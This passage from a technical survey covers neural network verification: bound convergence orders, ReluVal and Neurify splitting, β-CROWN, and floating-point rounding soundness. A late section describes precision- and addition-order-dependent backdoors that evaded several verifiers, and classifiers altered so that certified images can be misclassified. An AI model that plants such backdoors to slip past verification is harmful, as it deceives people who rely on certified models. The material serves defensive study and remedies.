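A bound has order of convergence k if its excess width shrinks in proportion to the kth power of the box width. Halving the box width therefore halves the excess at order 1 and cuts it to a quarter at order 2. As Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *Bivariate range functions with superior convergence order*, plain interval arithmetic generally has order 1 and the mean-value form has order 2.

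Affine arithmetic also reaches order 2 if the functions it approximates are smooth. For a function f with a second derivative on an interval of width w, the error of the Chebyshev line is at most

w²·max|f″|/16.

The bound follows from considering the line that agrees with f at two points p and q, each w/(2√2) from the midpoint. The difference between f(x) and this line is ½·f″(ξ)(x − p)(x − q) for some ξ in the interval, and (x − p)(x − q) has absolute value at most w²/8. The Chebyshev line has the smallest maximum error of all lines, so its error is no larger than this line's. For a parabola, the Chebyshev line's error equals the bound.

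Alefeld and Lohner (1985), in *On Higher Order Centered Forms*, state the matching theorem for centered forms. Write f(x) = f(c) + (x − c)·h(x), where h(x) is the slope from the centre c. If h is continuous on the box X, and the interval H that encloses its values is at most σ times as wide as X for some constant σ, then each end of f(c) + (X − c)·H lies within 2σw² of the corresponding end of the true range. For x(10 − x) with centre 4, h(x) is 6 − x, so H is as wide as X and σ is 1. The mean-value form needs a similar condition on its enclosure of the derivative, a result that *Hybridization of interval methods and evolutionary algorithms for solving difficult optimization problems* (2020) credits to Krawczyk and Nickel (1982).

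The benefit of order 2 grows with the number of inputs, n. Stolfi and de Figueiredo estimate that enclosing a function to within a tolerance δ takes on the order of 1/δⁿ evaluations with intervals, but 1/δ^(n/2) with affine forms. For two inputs and a tolerance of 0.01, that is roughly 10,000 evaluations with intervals and 100 with affine forms, ignoring constant factors.

### First-order convergence at a kink

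ReLU has no second derivative at zero, so the Chebyshev bound above does not apply to an unstable neuron. The error for such a neuron is −ul/(2(u − l)). On a symmetric interval of width w, where u = w/2 and l = −w/2, this equals w/8, so halving w only halves the error.

The theorem on centered forms fails too. With the centre at the kink, h is discontinuous, jumping from 0 to 1, and H stays at [0, 1]. Moving the centre to w/4 makes h continuous, but the slopes still fill [1/3, 1]. No constant σ works for all w, because H keeps its width while X shrinks.

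Neumaier (2002), in *Taylor forms*, stresses that a statement about order must hold with one constant for all boxes in a region, wherever their midpoints lie, because subdivision keeps moving the midpoint. Almost every small interval misses the kink, and the bound eventually becomes exact on intervals shrinking around any fixed point other than zero, but some of the pieces will always straddle zero.

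In the running example, o = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2), suppose both inputs lie in [−t, t]. The true range of o is [0, 2t], but the affine bound is [−t, 3t], which is twice as wide. A linear-bound verifier with lower slope 0 gets [0, 3t], which is 1.5 times as wide as the true range. These ratios are the same for every t because the network has no constants, so shrinking the box around the origin scales the bounds and the true range equally.

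Cutting the original box in half along x1 tightens the bound only a little. With x1 in [0, 1], both first-layer sums lie in [−1, 2] and the affine bound on o is [0, 8/3]. With x1 in [−1, 0], the bound is [−2/3, 4/3]. Together the halves give [−2/3, 8/3], compared with [−1, 3] before the cut.

The table compares uniform subdivision of this network with that of x(10 − x) on [3, 5].

| Pieces per input | x(10 − x), intervals | x(10 − x), affine forms | o, affine forms |
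|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | [15, 35] | [21, 27] | [−1, 3] |
| 2 | [18, 30] | [21, 25.5] | [−0.5, 2.5] |
| 4 | [19.5, 27.5] | [21, 25.125] | [−0.25, 2.25] |
| 8 | [20.25, 26.25] | [21, 25.031] | [−0.125, 2.125] |
| True range | [21, 25] | [21, 25] | [0, 2] |

Each time the number of pieces doubles, the affine excess falls to a quarter for the smooth function but only to half for the network, which is the rate of plain intervals on the smooth function. The network also has two inputs, so splitting each into eight pieces produces 64 boxes.

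### Exact bounds away from the kinks

Once a ReLU network has no unstable neurons on a piece, the network is affine there and the affine bound is exact. With a smooth activation such as tanh, however, the affine form has an error on every interval, no matter how narrow. Finding the exact range of a smooth function requires a different kind of argument, such as showing that the function is increasing. Neumaier describes a "bicentered" form that is often exact on narrow boxes, but only away from points where the derivative is zero.

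Branch and bound can therefore leave most of a ReLU network's input box in large pieces and cut finely only along the kinks. In n dimensions, a kink is a surface of dimension n − 1, so about 1/wⁿ⁻¹ pieces of width w touch it. The error there is proportional to w, so a tolerance of δ takes on the order of 1/δⁿ⁻¹ pieces, compared with 1/δ^(n/2) for a smooth function. With two inputs, both counts grow at the same rate. With one input, the ReLU function needs fewer pieces, because each cut leaves just one piece around each kink. With the five inputs of an ACAS Xu network, the smooth function needs far fewer, on the order of 1/δ^2.5 compared with 1/δ⁴.

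### Where the extreme value lies

A verifier only has to show that the output stays within a limit, so its bound rarely has to be tight everywhere. When the input region is split, the hardest pieces to discard are those where the output is near its extreme value.

Smooth functions are also at their worst here. On [5 − r, 5 + r], x(10 − x) has the true range [25 − r², 25], and the affine product gives [25 − r², 25 + r²]. This is twice as wide as the true range for every r, the same factor as in the ReLU example. But for r = t = 0.01, the excess width is 0.0001 for the smooth function and 0.02 for the network.

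In global optimisation, this difficulty causes what Neumaier calls the cluster effect, where many small boxes around the minimum remain undecided. Kearfott and Du analysed it in the 1990s, and a rough calculation reproduces their main result. At distance d from a smooth minimum, the function has risen in proportion to d², and the program can drop a box once this rise exceeds the excess of the box's bound. With a first-order bound, undecided boxes of width w extend to a distance proportional to √w, so their number along each input grows like 1/√w as the boxes shrink. With a second-order bound, the distance is proportional to w and the number along each input stays roughly constant, although the total is still exponential in the number of inputs.

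A third-order bound would remove the cluster in all but badly conditioned cases. Cornelius and Lohner constructed such bounds for functions of one variable in 1984, although Messine, who used affine arithmetic in interval branch and bound, later wrote that none was known. Zhang and colleagues have since provided third- and fourth-order bounds for functions of two variables, and found that third order best balanced tightness and computation. These constructions need higher derivatives, so they cannot help at a kink.

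For a ReLU network, the effect of splitting depends on where the output reaches its extreme value. If it does so at a corner of the input box, away from every kink, the bound becomes exact once the sub-box containing that corner has no unstable neurons. If the extreme is a sharp peak at a kink, the output falls in proportion to the distance from the peak, and a first-order bound leaves a roughly constant number of undecided boxes, as a second-order bound does for a smooth function. If the output stays at its extreme value along a whole kink, undecided boxes remain all along it.

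In the running example, splitting works well for the upper bound and poorly for the lower one. Suppose a verifier uses only affine forms and halves both input ranges in every round. To prove that o is below 2.01, it has to handle the kinks only where they meet the edge x1 = 1, at the corners (1, 1) and (1, −1). Two boxes remain open after each round until the proof is complete in round seven. Proving that o is above −0.01 also takes seven rounds, but the number of open boxes doubles each time and reaches 64 after round six, because the output is 0 throughout the wedge x1 ≤ −|x2| and both edges of that wedge are kinks. The plain interval bound proves this lower bound at once, but it helps much less in deeper networks.

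### ReluVal's refinement loop

ReluVal took its version of branch and bound directly from interval optimisation. For each box, it computes an output range with symbolic intervals. If the range satisfies the property, the box is verified. Otherwise, ReluVal evaluates the network at a sample point, by default the midpoint of the box. If the output violates the property, the point is a counterexample. If not, ReluVal bisects the box along one input and repeats the procedure on both halves.

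How much splitting tightens the bounds depends on which input is split. In the small steering network from the section on linear bounds, plain intervals bound the output (2x + 3y) − (x + y) by [0, 22], which is too loose to prove that it stays at or below 20. Bisecting y tightens this to [2, 20], which proves the property, but bisecting x gives only [1, 21], which is still too loose.

ReluVal chooses with the smear function, which Wang and colleagues take from Kearfott's work on interval root-finding and global search. The score of input j is

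|J_j|·w(X_j),

where |J_j| is the largest absolute value in the interval that encloses the partial derivative, and w(X_j) is the width of the input's range. ReluVal gets the derivative intervals from the interval Jacobian and bisects the input with the highest score. In the steering network, the derivatives are 1 and 2 and the widths are 2 and 4. The scores are therefore 2 for x and 8 for y, so the rule picks the input that leads to a proof. The pseudocode in the paper uses the upper end of the derivative interval without taking absolute values, which would rank an input with a strongly negative derivative last. That would make the search slower but not unsound.

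ReluVal also uses these derivative intervals to test for monotonicity. If the partial derivative with respect to an input cannot change sign on the box, the output is largest at one end of that input's range and smallest at the other. ReluVal then replaces the range with its two endpoints and never has to split it.

This test solves the running example without splitting. The interval Jacobian on the original box is ([0, 2], [−1, 1]), so o never decreases as x1 grows. Its maximum must therefore occur at x1 = 1, where the first-layer sums are 1 + x2 and 1 − x2. Neither can be negative, so both neurons are stable and o is 2. At x1 = −1 neither sum can be positive, so o is 0. These two evaluations on smaller boxes give the true range [0, 2], which subdivision only approaches.

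Wang and colleagues also prove that refinement converges. If each input is cut into N equal parts, the excess width is at most 2L·w(X)/N, where L is a Lipschitz constant of the interval computation. This is a first-order guarantee, in line with the behaviour at a kink. They suggest that networks with small Lipschitz constants will converge faster, but L ignores cancellation between layers and can be far larger than the network's own constant. Their formula also takes the union of only N boxes, whereas covering the input region requires all Nᵈ boxes for d inputs.

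### ReluVal on ACAS Xu

Wang and colleagues compared ReluVal with Reluplex, a solver that treats each ReLU as a logical choice between two linear cases. They used 15 properties of the ACAS Xu networks, ten of them from the Reluplex paper. The table shows five of these, along with times reported later for Neurify.

| Property | Reluplex (seconds) | ReluVal (seconds) | Neurify (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
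| 1 | over 443,560 | 14,603 | 459 |
| 2 | 123,420 | 117,243 | 16,492 |
| 6 | 220,331 | 46.6 | 1.5 |
| 7 | over 86,400 | 9,240 | 564 |
| 12 | 2,556 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| All 15 | over 1,513,000 | 177,844 | 19,301 |

ReluVal was faster than Reluplex on every property, but the speedup ranged from 1.05 times on property 2 to over 24,000 times on property 12. Wang and colleagues report an average speedup of 200, and the median of the speedups they list is 107. Total time fell by a factor of at least 8.5, a reduction limited by property 2, which took two thirds of ReluVal's time. Part of the advantage comes from parallel hardware, because ReluVal can check separate boxes on separate processor cores, while solvers like Reluplex are hard to parallelise.

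Input splitting also shows where in the input range a property holds. In one test, the distance to the intruder varied from 400 to 10,000 while the other four inputs were fixed. ReluVal cut this range into about 262,000 pieces and proved that no violation occurs below a distance of about 6,402. It also found counterexamples in all 40 test cases with known violations. A standard gradient-based attack found them in 24 cases when it started from 50 random points, and in 6 when it started from 10.

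An ablation shows how much each component contributes. The depth of a box is the number of cuts that produced it.

| Component | Reduction in average depth | Reduction in running time |
|---|---|---|
| Symbolic intervals | 49.28% | 99.99% |
| Choosing the input by its influence | 10.85% | 96.04% |
| Monotonicity test | 0.50% | 16.91% |

Each further level of splitting can double the number of boxes, so removing five levels from a full tree saves about 97% of the work. Symbolic intervals made by far the largest difference, so the quality of the bound on each box mattered more than how ReluVal split the boxes. The monotonicity test, which solves the running example outright, contributed little on ACAS Xu, probably because the derivative intervals are so wide after six hidden layers that they usually contain both positive and negative values.

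Neurify then reduced the total time by another factor of nine. Wang and colleagues attribute this gain to its tighter treatment of unstable neurons, which again suggests that the speedup came from tighter bounds on each box.

### Why input splitting fails for images

Bisecting each of five inputs produces 32 boxes, but bisecting each of the 784 pixels in an image of a handwritten digit produces 2^784, which is too many to check. Bisecting only a few pixels does not help much either. If all pixels contribute equally to the width of an affine bound, bisecting one narrows the bound on each half by less than 0.1%.

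ReluVal's results on a digit classifier with two hidden layers of 512 neurons reflect this. It proved 956 of 1,000 images robust when each pixel could change by at most one grey level, and 721 at two levels, but the share then fell quickly towards zero. In later tests on similar networks, it always timed out at perturbations of five or more levels.

Wang and colleagues therefore built Neurify to split on neurons instead of inputs. It picks an unstable neuron with input z and considers the cases z > 0 and z ≤ 0 separately. The neuron is stable in each case, so it needs no relaxation. Neurify chooses which neuron to split using the gradient of the output with respect to each neuron, adapting the method ReluVal uses to choose inputs.

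For each case, Neurify uses a linear solver to check whether a violation is possible given the input box, the condition on z, and the linear bounds on the outputs. If the solver finds none in either case, the property holds. If it returns a point, Neurify runs the network on that point to see whether it is a real counterexample. If the point is only an artefact of the remaining relaxations, Neurify splits another neuron.

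On a convolutional digit classifier with 4,804 ReLUs, linear bounds alone left 58 of 100 images undecided for perturbations of five grey levels. Neuron splitting reduced this to 12. With splitting, 90 images remained undecided at ten levels but only 45 at 25 levels, probably because counterexamples are easier to find in a larger region.

Neuron splitting also has an exponential worst case. *Learning to Split* (2025) notes that fixing the state of every ReLU turns the network into a single affine function, but that N ReLUs allow up to 2^N combinations of states. In practice, many neurons are stable from the start, each split can make others stable, and the verifier drops a branch once the bound on that branch proves the property. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) reports that splitting on ReLUs scales better than splitting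 on inputs. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) says that most modern verifiers combine ReLU case splitting with bound propagation.

### Making the bounds use the split

Fixing a neuron's state removes its relaxation error, but it also restricts the inputs, and ordinary bound propagation cannot use that restriction. In the running example, when both neurons are active, the output is 2·x1, which ranges over [−2, 2] on the whole box. But both neurons are active only where x1 + x2 ≥ 0 and x1 − x2 ≥ 0, and 2·x1 cannot be negative there.

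Neurify recovers this information with a linear solver, which takes too much computation for large networks. β-CROWN instead builds the conditions into the bound itself. For any multipliers β1 and β2 that are not negative, every input in this case satisfies

2·x1 ≥ 2·x1 − β1(x1 + x2) − β2(x1 − x2),

because the two subtracted terms cannot be negative. Setting both multipliers to 1 makes the right-hand side 0, so the lower bound rises from −2 to 0, the exact value. Every non-negative choice is sound, so β-CROWN can adjust the multipliers by gradient steps, together with the free lower slopes. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, note that neuron splits may not tighten linear bounds without such multipliers.

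A verifier can also use linear conditions to shrink the box. Suppose the goal in the running example is to prove that o is at most 2.5. Back-substitution gives o ≤ x1 + 2, which is too loose, but it implies that any violation must have x1 > 0.5, so the verifier can discard the other three quarters of the box. On the remaining part, both sums lie in [−0.5, 2], and the new upper bound is 1.6·x1 + 0.8, which is at most 2.4. This proves the property without splitting.

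*Clip-and-Verify* (2025) applies this idea during branch and bound, using linear conditions from either neuron splits or the property itself. It also uses these conditions to tighten the ranges of hidden neurons. The method runs on graphics processors without an external solver and is part of α,β-CROWN, the winner of the 2025 competition. It closely resembles a procedure from Makino's thesis on Taylor models, which Neumaier reviewed in 2002. In that procedure, the linear part of an approximation bounds how far the maximum can lie from one corner, and the program discards the rest of the box and repeats.

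### Cutting the input space along a kink

Input splitting has remained useful for networks with few inputs. Its main weakness is that its cuts run parallel to the axes while most kinks do not, and recent work tries to remove this weakness. Hjort and Rezine (2026), in *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification*, illustrate the problem with a network that computes max(x, y) as x + ReLU(y − x), for x and y in [0, 1]. The goal is to prove that the output is at most 1, but linear bounds give 1.5. After n bisections of x towards 1, the bound for the last piece is 1 + 1/(2ⁿ + 1), which is still above 1 because the kink always runs through the piece that contains the corner (1, 1).

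ReluVal's monotonicity test would settle this example, because max(x, y) never decreases in either input and equals 1 at (1, 1). The difficulty remains for networks whose derivative intervals contain both positive and negative values, which happens often in deeper networks.

Hjort and Rezine's tool, DCut, cuts the input space along the kink. It uses the linear lower and upper bounds on an unstable neuron's input to form up to three regions. The neuron is active where the lower bound is at least 0, inactive where the upper bound is at most 0, and undetermined in the region between them. DCut then rotates the coordinates so that one axis is perpendicular to the cut, and uses a small linear program to find a box around each region in these coordinates.

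In the max example, the region y ≥ x is a triangle, and the rotated box around it contains points outside the original square. The bound in the new coordinates is therefore still 1.5, an instance of the wrapping effect. But the neuron is now known to be active, so DCut uses this fact to repeat the analysis in the original coordinates. There the output equals y, which proves the bound of 1 with only one split.

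On the ACAS Xu benchmark, DCut analysed fewer subproblems than ReluVal in 93.5% of cases, but it was faster in only 11.6% because every cut requires solving linear programs. On one instance of property 1, DCut needed 17,532 verified pieces and ReluVal needed 621,592. On one instance of property 3, DCut needed 64 and ReluVal needed 33,000. DCut also uses Neurify's tighter relaxation, so if the ReluVal baseline ran with its original constant bounds, some of the reduction comes from the relaxation rather than the cuts. Hjort and Rezine did not compare DCut with tools that split on neurons, though they list integration with α,β-CROWN as future work.

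ACAS Xu is also no longer a demanding test. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) reports that the fastest tools settle many of its network–property pairs in under three seconds. ReluVal averaged more than five minutes per network on property 1, although on older hardware.

Current research on splitting mostly aims to improve decisions within the search. *Learning to Split* uses reinforcement learning to choose which neuron to split next. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* keeps an existing rule for choosing neurons but changes the order in which the verifier visits the subproblems.

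Input and neuron splitting can also be combined. Akinwande and colleagues do this in CLIPPER, an algorithm for verifying systems in which a neural network controls a physical process with smooth nonlinear dynamics, such as a vehicle, over several time steps. CLIPPER represents the controller and the dynamics in one computational graph. It encloses the dynamics between linear functions with adjustable slopes and tightens these enclosures by splitting the range of a state variable, since narrower ranges quickly reduce the error of enclosing a smooth function. In the controller, it splits on the signs of unstable neurons, because fixing a ReLU's sign removes its error completely.

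## Accounting for rounding errors

The bounds in the previous sections assume exact arithmetic, but computers round most results to limited precision. This can make a proof wrong in two ways. Rounding in the verifier's calculation can produce a bound that excludes a value the network reaches, and the deployed network can itself round to outputs that the exact function never takes. Numerical analysts built protection against the first error into their methods from the start, and many network verifiers adopted it, but few deal with the second.

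### Rounding in the classical methods

Interval and affine arithmetic belong to what Stolfi and de Figueiredo call self-validated computation. Numerical analysts originally developed it to certify programs too complex for a theoretical error analysis. The same techniques could also cover uncertain inputs, which is how they came to be used to bound a function over a region.

For intervals, outward rounding is enough. The program rounds every lower endpoint down and every upper endpoint up, so the computed interval always contains the exact one.

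Affine forms need a different approach, because rounding a coefficient in either direction can produce an unsound bound. Suppose a computer keeps two decimal places, and let x = ε1 and y = x/3. Rounding the coefficient of y away from zero gives y = 0.34·ε1, whose range contains the true range of y. But computing x − 2y with this rounded form gives ε1 − 0.68·ε1 = 0.32·ε1, with range [−0.32, 0.32]. This bound is unsound because the true result is x/3, which ranges from −1/3 to 1/3. Rounding 1/3 down to 0.33 instead makes the range of y itself too narrow.

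Stolfi and de Figueiredo explain that an error in either direction changes the correlation between y and every other form that contains ε1. This breaks the fundamental invariant, which requires one assignment of the noise symbols to reproduce all quantities at once. Their remedy is to add a fresh noise symbol whose weight is at least the sum of all the rounding errors in the operation. In the example, the error is about 0.0033, which rounds up to 0.01:

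y = 0.33·ε1 + 0.01·ε2

Now x − 2y = 0.34·ε1 − 0.02·ε2, and its range, [−0.36, 0.36], is sound. The program can safely round the new weight upward because no other form contains ε2 yet.

At an unstable ReLU, the symbol that covers the approximation error can also cover the rounding error. Weight layers create no symbols in exact arithmetic, but accounting for rounding could require one for every neuron. A large network would then accumulate symbols even where all its neurons are stable.

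### How verifiers protect their own calculations

DeepZ avoids the extra symbols by storing each coefficient as an interval. In the example, y becomes [0.33, 0.34]·ε1 and x − 2y becomes [0.32, 0.34]·ε1, with range [−0.34, 0.34]. This range is sound and slightly tighter than the one obtained with a fresh symbol. But y − y gives [−0.01, 0.01]·ε1 instead of 0, so the dependency problem returns on the scale of the rounding errors. Hansen's interval coefficients had the same weakness. Singh and colleagues also store the slope and offset of the ReLU rule as intervals with outward-rounded ends.

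DeepZ also adds error terms that cover rounding in the program under analysis. *Relational Abstract Domains for the Detection of Floating-Point Run-Time Errors* (Miné, 2004) introduced these terms to prove that critical software, such as avionics code, never overflows or divides by zero. For each addition in the program, the analysis widens every coefficient by a fraction 2^−p of its size, where p is the number of fraction bits in the program's number format (23 for 32-bit numbers). It also adds a tiny constant for results close to zero. The terms must match the program's number format, which may differ from the analyser's.

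*Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs*, which introduced a GPU version of DeepPoly called GPUPoly, reports that these safeguards double the memory and more than double the number of operations. They also prevent the use of standard optimised libraries for matrix arithmetic. PyRAT, by Lemesle and colleagues, also rounds outward, but only on CPUs, and users can switch this off for speed.

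ReluVal uses 32-bit numbers and rounds both numerical and symbolic intervals outward. Wang and colleagues illustrate the danger of rounding error with a neuron whose output lies in [0.00000001, 0.00000002]. If the computer keeps seven decimal places, this interval becomes [0, 0]. A weight of 1,000 in the next layer should give [0.00001, 0.00002], but the result is still [0, 0]. Symbolic bounds are harder to round safely, because raising a coefficient in an upper bound lowers that bound wherever the input is negative. Wang and colleagues do not explain how ReluVal handles this case.

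Their tests also showed that rounding errors caused Reluplex to report some false counterexamples, inputs that did not actually violate the property.

Other methods, including Fast-Lin, do not account for rounding errors. Sharp and Jacobson also ignored them in their work on neural surfaces and noticed no instabilities. Ignoring rounding is reasonable in graphics, where a rare error might spoil a few pixels, but it weakens a safety proof.

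### The ideal network and the deployed one

Even a verifier that makes no rounding errors can give a wrong answer about a deployed network. For example, suppose we add 2^24 to the input of each hidden neuron in the running example and subtract 2^25 from the output. On the shifted box, with x1 in [2, 3] and x2 in [−1, 1], both ReLUs stay active and the constants cancel, so the exact range of o is still [4, 6].

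In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, however, representable numbers just above 2^24 are 2 apart. At x1 = 3 and x2 = 0, each hidden neuron should hold 2^24 + 3, but the standard rounding rule changes this to 2^24 + 4. The deployed network therefore returns 8 instead of 6.

Affine arithmetic with rounding symbols misses this value. Carried out in the same 32-bit format, it gives

o = 4 + ε1 + 0.5·ε3 + 0.5·ε4,

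where ε3 and ε4 cover the verifier's rounding of the two central values. The range is [2, 6], which contains every output of the ideal network but excludes the 8 that the deployed network returns.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) argue in *No Soundness in the Real World* that verifiers bound the ideal network when they should bound the deployed one. They call a verifier theoretically sound if it bounds the ideal network's outputs, and practically sound if it bounds every output the deployed network can produce. Their main concern is that floating-point sums depend on the order of the additions. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 2^24 + 1 rounds back to 2^24, so adding 1 twice to 2^24 changes nothing, while adding the two ones first gives 2^24 + 2. The order varies with the hardware, the software library and the number of inputs processed together, and on parallel hardware it can vary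 from run to run.

Szász and colleagues prove that interval arithmetic contains the deployed result if it uses the same number format and order of additions, but it may not if the order differs. For example, interval arithmetic evaluates (1 + 1) + 2^24 exactly and returns only 2^24 + 2, which excludes the 2^24 that another order gives. There is also no simple worst order to check. Adding the numbers from largest to smallest does not always produce the smallest result, and Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the order that does is NP-hard.

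Their argument about zonotope methods uses sums of constants. Constants have no input uncertainty, so the affine forms reduce to intervals, and tracking correlations doesn't help. Miné's error terms, which DeepZ uses, make these intervals wider, but not always wide enough. Suppose the verifier adds nine ones and then 2^24. The exact sum is 2^24 + 9, and the error terms reduce the lower bound by only a few units. A deployed network that starts with 2^24 loses every 1 to rounding and returns 2^24, which is below that bound. DeepPoly and CROWN also reduce to interval arithmetic on such sums.

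GPUPoly's safeguard, which is meant to cover every order of execution, also appears to fail on this sum. GPUPoly moves each term of a sum to the next representable number before adding it. If the analysis adds the nine ones first in 32-bit arithmetic, its lower bound is 2^24 + 6, still above the possible result.

### Backdoors that verifiers missed

Szász and colleagues used such sums to build backdoors that depend on the deployment environment. They took a convolutional digit classifier trained to resist changes of up to 0.1 per pixel and added a detector neuron that computes a fixed sum. If the sum has a chosen value, extra connections shift the class scores by one position, and accuracy falls from 98.11% to 0.11%.

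One detector computes ω + 1 − ω, where ω is 2^24. The result is 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic, so the detector identifies the precision. Three others respond to the order of additions:

- Order1 repeats a pattern in which large numbers absorb a 1 before they cancel. Interval arithmetic in the usual order covers all its possible results.
- Order2 adds 512 small numbers that total 2, followed by ω and −ω. The usual order gives 2, but the result is 0 if ω comes first.
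- Order3 does the same with 512 ones. Very few orders lead interval arithmetic to include 0.

The order-based networks ran in eight environments, one for each combination of two software libraries, two kinds of processor and two batch sizes. Order1 activated in five environments, Order2 in one and Order3 in none. With PyTorch on a graphics processor, changing the batch size from 1 to 10 stopped Order1 from activating.

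They then used eight verifiers to try to prove robustness for 100 test images. Because each network could misclassify almost every image in some environment, a practically sound verifier should have proved none of them robust.

| Verifiers | Type of bound | Precision | Order1 | Order2 | Order3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepZ, RefineZono | Zonotopes | Missed | Detected | Detected | Missed |
| DeepPoly, RefinePoly | Linear bounds | Missed | Detected | Detected | Missed |
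| β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN, MN-BaB | Linear bounds | Missed | Detected | Missed | Missed |
| MIPVerify | Intervals, then exact optimisation | Missed | Detected | Missed | Missed |

Verifiers that missed a backdoor reported 94% to 97% of the images as robust, about the same as for the clean network. The four verifiers that detected Order2 all use the error terms described above, and Szász and colleagues suggest that the wider intervals may have covered the backdoor by accident. These four compute in 64-bit arithmetic, so their error terms are presumably for 64-bit rounding, which would explain why they missed a backdoor that activates in 32-bit deployments. β-CROWN and GCP-CROWN, both part of the α,β-CROWN framework, do not account for rounding errors.

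None of the tested environments triggered the backdoor, so the Order3 result concerns a deployment that could exist. Szász and colleagues acknowledge that the very large weights make their detectors easy to spot, but suggest spreading them over several layers. The experiments show that someone who controls the weights can defeat the verifiers, but they do not measure how often proofs fail for ordinary networks.

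### Bounding the deployed network

Szász and colleagues propose no remedy, and expect that practically sound verifiers will need strong assumptions about the environment. For the order of additions, however, a classical error bound removes the need to know it. Let u be the largest relative error of a single rounding, which is 2^−24 for 32-bit numbers. The computed sum of n products w1x1 + … + wnxn then differs from the exact sum by at most

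((1 + u)^n − 1)·(|w1x1| + … + |wnxn|),

plus a tiny term for results close to zero. This holds for every order of addition. In Order3, the exact sum is 512 and the absolute values add up to about 2^25. With n = 514, the error can be as large as about 1,028, so the resulting interval includes the 0 that triggers the backdoor.

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, builds a complete method on this bound. The usual Lipschitz certificate compares the margin, which is the top class's score minus a rival's, with L·ε, where L is a Lipschitz constant for the margin and ε is the permitted input change. A deployed network has no Lipschitz constant, because rounding can move its output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. Murray therefore keeps the constant of the ideal network and requires

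m(x) − L·ε − E₁ − E₂ > 0.

Here m(x) is the margin that the deployed network computes at x, E₁ bounds its rounding error at x, and E₂ bounds the rounding error at every input within distance ε. Both terms appear because the proof compares the deployed network with the ideal one twice, once at x and once at the nearby input.

Murray's certifier computes a bound on the rounding error layer by layer. Each layer multiplies the incoming error by roughly the norm of its weight matrix and adds its own rounding error, which grows with the size of the activations. The certifier also checks that no number can overflow. The same method corrects the bound in the modified running example. If each hidden neuron sums its inputs before adding the constant, its error is at most about 1, and the final sum adds an error of at most 2. The bound widens from [4, 6] to about [0, 10], which contains the deployed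 output of 8.

These worst-case errors can be much larger than the actual ones. Before deployment, an engineer can also run the network in 64-bit arithmetic and measure how far the 32-bit results differ. The 64-bit run also has rounding errors, but their bound is tiny, so the measurement gives a sound and much tighter estimate.

The table shows the share of test images that each method both classified correctly and proved robust. The last column uses Murray's modified version of GPUPoly, which underestimates 32-bit rounding error, so the results in that column favour GPUPoly.

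| Network | Murray, exact arithmetic | Murray, 32-bit | GPUPoly, exact arithmetic | GPUPoly, 32-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40% | 95.31% | 97.09% | 96.73% |
| Fashion MNIST | 79.54% | 79.08% | 49.43% | 17.49% |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95% | 27.52% | 41.26% | 3.00% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 75.37% | 75.01% | 74.46% | 52.13% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 71.25% | 70.06% | 54.54% | 0.69% |

Murray's method loses little except on CIFAR-10, where the share would be only 16.96% without the measurements. GPUPoly widens every product, and the widening compounds through the layers. Its unmodified 32-bit mode proves almost nothing on any network except the MNIST one. The comparison is not entirely even, because the networks were trained for Lipschitz certificates, while GPUPoly had the easier task of covering a box that fits inside Murray's region.

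Another approach is to verify the code that implements the network. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), Manino and colleagues tested general program verifiers on 912 tasks involving networks written as software. Without special models of the mathematical library, ESBMC solved 162 tasks and gave no wrong verdicts. CBMC solved 371, but reported violations in 121 cases where the property held. PeSCo made the more dangerous error of declaring 10 false properties true.

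### When the gap matters

In 32-bit arithmetic, the gap appears too small to affect most robustness proofs for networks that nobody has tampered with. Murray tested a formally verified certifier that computes in exact arithmetic, using the MNIST, Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers from the table above. Some of its certificates failed, but only for input changes between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. At the standard sizes of 0.141 to 0.3, an attack on every certified test image found no failures.

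A loose bound often leaves enough slack to absorb rounding errors, but a verifier that determines the exact limit of robustness leaves none. Jia and Rinard used this lack of slack in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) to find inputs that contradicted the proofs of two verifiers.

Networks from an untrusted source are a more serious concern. Murray added 1,000,000 to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the MNIST classifier and cancelled it in the output layer, much as in the modified running example. Test accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the exact certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 images. For 24 of them, the attack found an image within the permitted distance that the deployed network classified differently. The attack also succeeded on 204 certified images for Fashion MNIST and 370 for CIFAR-10. Murray's new certifier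 certified no images on the altered networks.

Low precision is the other main concern. In 64-bit arithmetic, Murray's method and GPUPoly lose no proofs when they account for the network's rounding, but in 16-bit arithmetic neither can prove a single image robust. Murray's theory also assumes standard rounding after every operation, which excludes some fused operations and specialised hardware. Engineers can instead make the deployment more predictable with libraries that always add in the same order, but *TAO* (2025) notes that these reduce performance and take considerable engineering effort.
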